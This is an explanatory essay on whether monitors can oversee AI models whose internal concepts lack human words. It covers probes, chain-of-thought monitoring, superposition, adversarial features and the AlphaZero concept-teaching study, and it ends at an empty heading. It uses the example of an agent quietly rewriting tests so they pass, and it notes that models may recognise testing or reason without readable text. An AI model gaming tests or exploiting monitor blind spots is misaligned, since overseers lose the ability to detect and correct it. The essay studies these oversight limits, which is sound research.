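# Can a monitor oversee an AI whose internal concepts have no human words?

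## What overseeing a model requires, and why it may get harder

AI oversight means finding out whether an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists three oversight tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor is a program, a person or another AI model that does the checking and can raise an alarm.

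Developers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing its inner workings by hand. Training sets the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It also produces the model's concepts, meaning the distinctions the model draws and reuses across many cases. Many of these match human concepts, but some may not. A machine-only concept is one that a model uses and people do not currently have. Several writers fear that such concepts will make oversight harder as models improve.

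### From an input to activations

A neural network processes lists of numbers by alternating weighted sums with non-linear operations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates one consequence with three colours squeezed into two dimensions. The example works well with numbers added, using an arrangement from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

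Suppose the input is a patch of light, given as an amount of red (r), of green (g) and of blue (b). The first layer of the network has room for only two numbers, and computes them like this:

a₁ = r − 0.5g − 0.5b

a₂ = 0.87g − 0.87b

The multipliers are weights, which training has fixed, and the two results are the activations. A pure red patch gives (1, 0), a pure green one (−0.5, 0.87) and a pure blue one (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from a common centre, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. Each arrow's direction represents a feature, such as "how much green there is". In general, if feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activations are the sum of all the fᵢwᵢ.

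Three arrows on a flat sheet cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the overlap can distort what a later layer reads. To measure green, the later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the green arrow and adds the results. A green patch scores 1, but a red patch scores −0.5 even though it contains no green. If the layer then sets negative scores to zero, a common operation called a ReLU, it recovers any single colour exactly. When red and green light appear together, however, each comes out at half strength. Equal amounts of all three colours give (0, 0), the same activations as darkness, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

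Networks can store more features than they have dimensions because most features are absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. Researchers studying a real model also have no list of its features to start from, so they have to estimate them from the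 activations.

Elhage and colleagues also did not settle what counts as a feature. They considered defining it as a property of the input that people can understand, but objected that AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, might find some chemical structure that helps its predictions and that people do not at first understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This early definition already allowed for concepts that only machines have.

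### What a monitor can read

An AI agent asked to fix a program so that its tests pass might quietly rewrite the tests instead. A monitor could catch this in three places.

A monitor could watch the agent's actions, meaning the commands it runs and the files it changes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full AISI report, examines this among other sources of evidence. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, Taylor describes it as a floor that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. An edited test file might be obviously incriminating, but a subtle flaw in ten thousand lines of new code probably is not.

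The monitor could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. If the agent has written that changing the test would be quicker than fixing the bug, the monitor has something close to a statement of intent. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Taylor ranks the chain of thought as the most informative signal currently available, and in the tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), reading it worked better than watching actions alone.

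The activations remain, and a monitor can read those even when the agent has written nothing revealing. (AISI adds a fourth source, the messages that AI systems send one another. As long as these are in ordinary text, a monitor can read them much as it reads the rest of what an agent writes.)

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. To build one for deception, researchers collect inputs labelled by whether the model deceives on them and record the model's activations at some layer. They then fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive inputs and low for the others. The probe computes this sum for each new input and flags those that score above a threshold. This takes little compute, and Taylor notes that developers have begun to use such probes in some products. In the colour network, a probe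 for green would have the weights (−0.5, 0.87). With a threshold of 0.75, it would flag a green patch and not a red one, but it would miss a yellow patch, which combines red and green light, because interference from red lowers the score to 0.5.

Shi and colleagues warn against reading too much into a probe's score, whether good or poor. A probe can score poorly even when the property is present. Their example stores two rare features in a single number, as the first minus the second. A probe based on a weighted sum can account for at most half the variation in either feature, but a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly, failing only when the two occur together. A good score shows that the information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the feature inside the model and see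 whether the behaviour changes.

Someone has to label the training examples, and that person must already know the category. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Xeno-Interpretability* that many other methods of looking inside models also start from a property that people can specify and then search for it.

### The weakening argument

If models have concepts that people lack, and the instruments start from concepts that people have, a gap opens. Call the following the weakening argument:

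1. Capable models form concepts for which people have no word.
2. As models improve, more of their behaviour depends on such concepts.
3. A monitor can track only what people can put in human terms.
4. So monitors track less of what drives a model's behaviour as its capability grows.

Premise 1 alone would be fairly harmless, since a model's machine-only concepts might make little difference to what it does. Premise 2 is the reason the problem may grow. Premise 3 connects the first two to monitors and is meant to cover everything monitors read. Written reasoning is in words, a person reviewing actions has to recognise what is wrong with them, and a probe needs labels.

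Suppose the repair agent's choice to rewrite the tests depends on an internal distinction that only partly matches the human idea of cheating, so that the same state also occurs in plenty of innocent work and is absent from some real cheating. A probe trained on examples that people have labelled "cheating" would then flag some innocent work and miss some real cheating, and people would struggle to describe the pattern in its errors.

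The four steps combine claims that different people have made for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put premise 1 most bluntly in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He complains that nobody knows what goes on inside the enormous tables of numbers, a problem that better instruments might solve. But he adds that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use", so what lay behind the numbers would translate poorly into human thinking even if people could see it. He wrote this about GPT-3, a weak model by present standards, so his claim that models are alien doesn't depend on their becoming more capable. He makes a separate argument about growing capability, which is that a system smarter than its overseers will search through options they never consider and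 rely on facts they don't know. That would be a problem even with an AI that thought entirely in human concepts.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines two limits on explaining AI decisions in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

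His case for unexplainability starts with a lender's AI that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. If it reports all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the top two, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits 98 facts that also affected the decision. He supports this with a counting argument. There are fewer short sequences than long ones, so no method can shorten every sequence without losing information, and some decisions will therefore have no faithful explanation shorter than the model and its data. His case for incomprehensibility rests on the length and difficulty of proofs. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves, but nothing guarantees that people will be able to follow such justifications.

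Yampolskiy's argument would support something like premise 3, though it is more about complexity than vocabulary. A decision could be too complex to follow even if every concept in it had a familiar name.

Pierucci and colleagues come closest to the argument set out here. They use "xeno-representation" to mean a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. Their central claim is that language models *may* have these, and they treat this as a question for experiment. They argue more firmly that current monitors rely on categories people can specify, such as deception or power-seeking, and that those categories may capture only part of how a model is organised inside.

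Finally, AISI reaches a conclusion much like step 4, mostly for different reasons. From 25 expert interviews and a literature review, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen, including models recognising when they are being tested and new designs that reason without producing any text. AISI lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that make today's methods work and may not last. However, Taylor reports that the experts disagreed about how common non-human concepts are and how much they matter.

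A monitor that tracks less than it used to may still be worth having, so the argument that oversight will weaken does not show that it is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not calling any of his difficulties impossible in principle. Yampolskiy's two results cover "certain decisions" and perfectly accurate explanations, and a monitor can raise a useful alarm without explaining anything perfectly. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he goes further and argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but this claim is about control as a whole and could be true even if every concept in the machine had an English name.

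### Separating, understanding and naming

In premise 3, "put in human terms" can mean that a monitor responds differently to two internal states, that someone knows what the difference between them means, or that there is a word for that difference.

In ordinary life, people can have some of these abilities without the others. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue, *goluboy*, and darker blue, *siniy*, where English has one. An English speaker can still see and understand the difference, and uses a phrase to describe it. Sperm whale calls are a harder case, because people can separate them without understanding them. Researchers can sort the calls by rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, and have found that the patterns combine in structured ways, but much of what the calls are for remains unknown. People can also have a word for something they can't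 separate. Everybody knows what "deception" means, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a probe that finds it.

Pierucci and colleagues make a similar distinction about states inside models. Researchers may be able to locate an internal state, reproduce it, and alter it to change the model's behaviour, yet be unable to say what it represents. They can still refer to it by a serial number, which carries no information about its meaning.

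So premise 3 could mean that a monitor can track only what it can separate, which is close to a truism. It could also mean that a monitor can track only what somebody understands, or only what has a word, and these claims are much stronger. Premise 1 is about missing words, and a missing word prevents a monitor from tracking a concept only if one of the stronger claims holds. What a monitor needs may also depend on the task. An alarm on a running model might need only separation, but an investigator who has to explain after an accident why the model acted as it did will have to know what the difference means.

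## What it means for a concept to lie beyond human vocabulary

Concepts can lie beyond human vocabulary in different senses, and some would cause a monitor much more trouble than others. For example, English has no single word for a change that makes a failing test pass but leaves the fault in the program. But one sentence can explain the idea, and anyone who has read it could pick out such changes in the repair agent's work. Other concepts might take a whole book to explain, and there may be some that nobody can explain.

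### Four grades

Suppose researchers find a concept in a model and want to know how far it lies from human ones. They could give a person new cases and see whether the person sorts them as the model does. What the person needs in order to succeed gives four grades:

- An unnamed concept has no word, but a short description is enough. The change that makes a test pass without fixing the fault is one.
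- An unwieldy concept has a description that a person could follow, but only a very long one. In some countries the legal definition of a tax resident runs to many pages.
- An example-only concept is one that a person can learn from labelled cases but not from any description. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, and few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.
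- A closed concept is one that no person could learn by any route.

Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects, the three main options given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grading a concept by how people sort cases treats it as an ability, so we can compare a person with a network without deciding whether the network thinks.

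A description of a concept counts only if a person can follow it and apply it. Otherwise, every concept in a network would count as describable, however unwieldy the description, because the network's weights already specify everything it computes.

How far a concept lies beyond human vocabulary also depends on what the learner already knows. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and struggles to explain how it works. Much of the difficulty would be that each explanation depends on others. If a definition takes ten words, and each of those words takes ten more to define, a definition four layers deep takes 10,000 plain words. Someone who already knows the intermediate terms needs only ten. New vocabulary can therefore make an unwieldy concept short enough to define easily, even if it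 still has no name.

A person who sorts the new cases correctly shows that the concept is within human reach. Failure alone doesn't establish that the concept is beyond human reach, because the teaching might have succeeded with a better description, better examples or a better pupil.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from two overlapping sets, the concepts humans have (H) and the concepts machines have (M). They expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, a single activation that tracks reasonably well whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call its concept "sentiment" with a small M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet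 worked out.

"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. It demonstrates the idea by training a few such words into a language model. The paper argues that successful words are neither too specific nor too general to be useful. Hardly anyone would use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys little. The paper also argues that new words can be combined with other words, and that an unfamiliar label makes researchers less likely to read their own ideas into a network.

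A new word lets people refer to a concept, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can do this without understanding it. They think a new word will succeed only if the concept lies just outside what people currently understand, close enough that people can learn it with help. That would rule out closed concepts, which people could name but not understand.

Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them into longer descriptions, as they often do when they learn something new. Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but reply that the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

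A concept that takes 10,000 words to define is a good reason to coin a word, but it supports a weaker claim than the title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary." If every machine concept could be described in existing words, some descriptions might be unwieldy, but people could still understand all the concepts slowly. Hewitt and colleagues also quote Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world, but this doesn't show that any particular concept lies outside those limits.

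Hewitt and colleagues could have given a stronger reply to the claim, as they word it, that "We can't understand what we can't describe". A friend's voice on the telephone is a counterexample, because people recognize it without being able to describe it. A word introduced by definition only abbreviates what people could already say, but a word learned from examples because no description works lets them say something new. The chess concepts they mention, which grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero, may be of this kind.

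Experiments are needed to show whether better models also have stranger concepts. One view is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. Superhuman performance alone doesn't imply a wider gap, however. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division using only ideas that children learn at school, and an AI system might likewise do better than people because it is faster or makes fewer mistakes.

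The other two views come from people who hope to break networks down into their mechanisms. Some of them think an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits would explain everything it does. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps could keep up as models grow. They add that neuroscientists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to understand the worm. Others think the ideal explanation is exact and uses as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody would want an explanation at the level of atoms, and that it isn't obvious which higher level is right. Both replies are reasonable if the aim is for people to understand a model, but a monitor might use a map to distinguish two states that nobody understood.

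### Three hard cases

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example of a concept that only machines have comes from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and the program went on to win the game and the match. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern in the position that people do not yet understand.

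AlphaGo's surprising move is hard to grade because there may be no concept behind it. Anyone can describe the move itself, a stone placed on a particular point, but a concept has to recur across many cases. A single surprising move could instead have come from AlphaGo's search, which examined far more continuations than a person could. To show that a concept was involved, researchers would have to find a pattern in the activations that recurs in other positions and affects the choice of move. They could then test whether players can learn to spot it.

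We have much better evidence about the features behind adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these alterations can work by changing patterns that really do help predict what a picture shows.

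In their definitions, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture x, shifted so that it averages zero across all pictures. Take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so f tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary changes each picture slightly, in the most damaging way allowed. A useful but non-robust feature helps with ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong class.

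Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn from non-robust features alone. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph slightly so that an existing classifier would assign it to a class they had picked at random. They then labelled the photograph with that class, so a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

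Visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened may account for a small part of that score. In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class by a fixed rule, so every picture of a dog might be labeled a cat. Anything visible in the pictures would now mislead the classifier on ordinary photographs, but it still got 43.7% of them right.

Not every adversarial example works like this. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers superposition as a rival explanation. But the training results are hard to explain unless the altered pictures contained information that is useful to a network and invisible to people.

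Ilyas and colleagues call these features incomprehensible to humans and conclude that, as long as models rely on them, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This supports part of the weakening argument, but it doesn't show that the features are closed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons people miss them. Human eyesight may not be sharp enough, in which case an instrument might help, or people may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. The paper also describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images, so people may partly grasp what the machine responds to.

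Ilyas and colleagues trained networks to use the features, including five networks of different designs, but didn't try to teach the features to people. A monitor that is itself a network could therefore respond to features that nobody can see.

The network that learned to add shows the opposite danger of thinking a concept is more alien than it is. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours where counting past the end starts again at zero. The network soon memorised the 30% of all possible pairs it was trained on, but it needed around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Its weights were tables of numbers with no obvious connection to addition.

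Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was adding by rotation. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle at the angle wa. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so a larger k means a bigger turn for each step. The network does the same for the second number, b, and combines the two using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

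sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single slow rotation would barely separate neighbouring answers, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998. The network instead adds the scores from five rotations, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

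When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs.

The cosine of a number at frequency 35 has no everyday name, and nobody thinks about it when adding. But it can be described briefly and exactly to anyone who knows trigonometry, so the concept lacks only a name. The mathematics existed long before the network did, and researchers only had to discover that it applied. This also weakens Hewitt and colleagues' objection to exact explanations, because the exact mechanism in this case was simple enough for people to understand.

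Still, this was an easy case, because the network was tiny and Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what task it performed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on networks that learn related mathematical operations, notes that this frequency analysis is specific to modular addition. Even on modular addition, networks don't always use the same method. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), some use an unfamiliar "Pizza" algorithm, which researchers could also interpret.

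### Could a concept be closed to everyone?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly alien system of concepts makes no sense. He treats a system of concepts, or conceptual scheme, as a language or a set of languages that people can translate into one another. An alien scheme would then be a language with no translation into ours. But something has to make it a language rather than noise, and the usual suggestion is that it organises the world or fits experience.

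Davidson objects that organising needs things to organise. A person can organise the shirts and shoes in a closet, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and not its contents. Two languages that organise the same things have those things in common, which gives a translator somewhere to start. Against the idea that schemes fit experience, he argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, for whom a theory of truth for a language must state the condition under which each sentence is true. Stating that condition in English means translating the sentence into English, so Davidson thinks people do not understand the idea of truths that nobody could translate.

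Partial failures of translation are easier to understand, because people can describe a local gap against a background they share. Even then, Davidson argues, no general principle settles whether people differ in their beliefs or in their concepts. If a friend calls a ketch a yawl, he may have mistaken one type of boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. Similarly, if the sentiment neuron responds to a sarcastic review as positive, the model might have its own concept of sentiment, or it might have the human concept and have failed to detect the sarcasm. When Hewitt and colleagues claim that even shared concepts differ, they are to some extent choosing between these descriptions.

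Davidson's argument counts against the idea that all of a model's concepts could be closed. It doesn't rule out one closed concept among many familiar ones, or concepts that are unnamed, unwieldy or conveyed only by example. It is also hard to apply to activations, because it is about speakers who believe sentences to be true. Researchers can change an activation and see how the model's behaviour changes, so they can have good evidence that a model uses a distinction before anyone can translate it.

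The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the possibility that Davidson's argument leaves open. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could notice that physical events need explaining, but it would never arrive at the concept of an atom. McGinn thinks people are in a similar position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that introspection doesn't reveal this property and human minds cannot form a concept of it.

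Human minds probably have such limits, since all other animal minds do. But McGinn's argument applies only to closed concepts, and it shows at most that some could exist. It gives no reason to think that any AI model has one. McGinn grants that a long history of failing to solve a problem suggests, but doesn't prove, that humans can't solve it, and people have studied the inside of neural networks for much less time than they have puzzled over consciousness.

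Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the true theory and be unable to make intuitive sense of it. They argue that his evidence concerns only the second kind. Engineers could face this second kind of failure with an AI model. They might have a formula that predicts exactly when a feature will be active, but no idea why a model would have such a feature. They could still run the formula on a computer and use it in a monitor.

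### Which concepts would trouble a monitor

Concepts that have no name but can be described briefly should cause almost no trouble. A developer can put the description into a reviewer's instructions or use it to label examples for a probe, and can coin a word if the concept comes up often.

A computer can apply an unwieldy concept's very long definition to every case, but a person checking an alarm cannot keep 10,000 words in mind. That person would probably work from a summary, which might omit whatever mattered in that case. Yampolskiy's lender misleads an applicant in a similar way, by reporting only two of its hundred reasons.

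Example-only concepts, which people can recognise but not define, cause more difficulty, though how much depends on the oversight task. People can still label cases, so developers can train a probe and run it while the model is in use. But before release, auditors couldn't write a rule forbidding the behaviour, because they couldn't say what the rule covers. After an accident, an investigator could report that the model's internal state resembled certain earlier ones, but couldn't explain the resemblance to a court or a regulator. If two experts disagreed about a case, they would have no definition to settle it.

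Closed concepts would hinder oversight most, because no person could label the cases. A monitor might still separate them, just as Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers learned from features that nobody could see, but those classifiers had labels from another network. A developer monitoring for danger would also need labels, perhaps from recording which internal states came before recognisable harm. That would require waiting for harm or provoking it in tests, and no person could check whether the monitor had grouped a new case correctly.

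Having no word is the weakest of these conditions because concepts of all four grades meet it. Knowing that a concept has no word therefore gives us almost no information about how hard it would be to explain, teach or detect. Premise 1 of the weakening argument is only that words are missing. The argument would be a problem for monitoring in general only if capable models relied on concepts that people cannot learn even from examples, and on concepts whose effects people could not recognise in time to train a monitor on them.

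## Concepts found in a chess program and taught to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any human player. It is a good test of premise 1 of the weakening argument, that capable models form concepts that people have no word for. People have studied chess for centuries and named many of its ideas, so a useful idea they still lack is probably not obvious.

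AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move the search explored most.

The first researchers to look inside AlphaZero searched for human concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a broad range of these concepts and showed when in training, and where in the network, each one appears. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet it learned much that players would recognise, which counts against the view that an AI's concepts must be alien from the start.

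But a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already labelled, so McGrath and colleagues could not have discovered one that people lacked. They also left out the program's search, and with it the sequences of moves that make up a plan. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to fill both gaps in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later published in PNAS. Their study is the best-documented attempt to find concepts that only a machine has and teach them to people.

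### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels. In any position, AlphaZero's search compares many lines of play, which are sequences of moves and replies. When AlphaZero chose one line over another that it rated clearly worse, they assumed that some concept, such as giving the pieces more room, explained the choice. They then looked for a direction in the activations that scored higher throughout the chosen line than throughout the rejected one.

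To find advanced concepts, they needed difficult positions. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final version and a slightly weaker one, from late in training, preferred different moves. For each position they set up this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here v is the concept vector, with one weight for each activation in the layer under study. z⁺(t) is the layer's activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is its activations at the same depth in a rejected line picked out at move j. The dot is the same weighted sum that a probe computes. T is the number of moves Schut and colleagues follow, either 5 or 10, and J is the last move at which they pick out a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small sets most weights to zero, which suits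 their definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge" with nothing irrelevant in it. They reverse the inequality when the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

The problem is convex, which means that any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall, so standard software can solve it. Taken literally, though, the formula is solved by setting every weight to zero, which is useless: both sides are then always equal, and ‖v‖₁ is as small as it can be. A working version must include a constraint that keeps some positive gap between the two sides.

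Suppose the required gap is 1 and the layer has only two activations. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. The smallest vector that works is (1, 0), which gives gaps of 2 and 1. It puts all its weight on the first activation, which is higher in the chosen line both times, and none on the second, which is higher after one move but lower after two.

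Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At the end of the network's main body, the inequalities held in new cases 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes from a collection of puzzles, and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so the network evidently uses those vectors. They report this second check only for human themes, so there is less direct evidence that the new vectors also influence play.

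Even so, the method is relevant to premise 3, that a monitor can track only what people can put in human terms, because the method needs only a record of what AlphaZero chose and rejected.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. The first filter was teachability, which they tested on another network before involving any people. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept they collected prototypes, positions in which the concept vector favours AlphaZero's chosen line throughout. They then took the latest saved version that agreed with AlphaZero's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions, and trained it to reduce

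Σₓ Σₐ P(a|x) log[P(a|x) / Q(a|x)]

where x runs over the training prototypes and a over the possible moves. P(a|x) is the probability that AlphaZero's network gives to move a in position x, and Q(a|x) is the student's. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly and grows when the student gives little weight to moves that AlphaZero favours. They then measured agreement on n prototypes that the student had not seen:

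A = (1/n) Σₓ 1[student's top move in x = AlphaZero's top move in x]

The bracket is 1 when the moves match and 0 when they don't. Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than those trained on prototypes.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing a student. Many of the lost candidates may have been removed only because no saved version of AlphaZero was weak enough on the concept to serve as the student, so the figure does not show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

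The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They first compared the rank of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all the activations in a set. At the end of the network's main body, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In a layer that feeds the policy, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw positions had nearly equal ranks, 730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, so the extra directions did not come from more varied boards.

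They then gave each concept vector v a novelty score:

N(k) = min over β of ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢgᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are k perpendicular directions extracted from the human games' activations, and the gᵢ are k such directions from AlphaZero's games. The β and γ are the multipliers that rebuild v most closely from each set. Each term is the part of v that a set fails to rebuild, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild v more closely. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

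"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares the positions that people reach with those that AlphaZero reaches. It doesn't measure what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get to use it, because human opponents avoid the positions where it matters.

### The grandmasters' scores

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, had also worked on McGrath and colleagues' study, so at least one of them already knew AlphaZero's play well.

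Each player worked at home on three or four concepts. In the first phase they spent two hours choosing moves in four puzzles per concept. In the second they had an hour to study the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. In the third they had two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed faulty reasoning.

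Schut and colleagues report percentages, and say that three players saw 36 puzzles each and one saw 48. If those totals count the first set again in the second phase, the three players each answered 12 puzzles before the lesson and 12 after it, and the fourth answered 16 before and 16 after. The percentages fit these numbers exactly.

| Player | Before | After | Correct answers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
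| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

Every player improved, but their combined score rose only from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before.

The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), reports that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and Schut calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies at least 0.3. The gain would then be a good deal less certain.

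A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. Schut acknowledges that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they had not studied, so they may have learned to look for the kind of move an engine would play rather than the particular concepts. She replies that such players already work with engines constantly, which is a fair point but doesn't replace a control group. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, although she divided them at random. On the other hand, the results may understate what the players learned, because in the third phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

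### What the players may have learned

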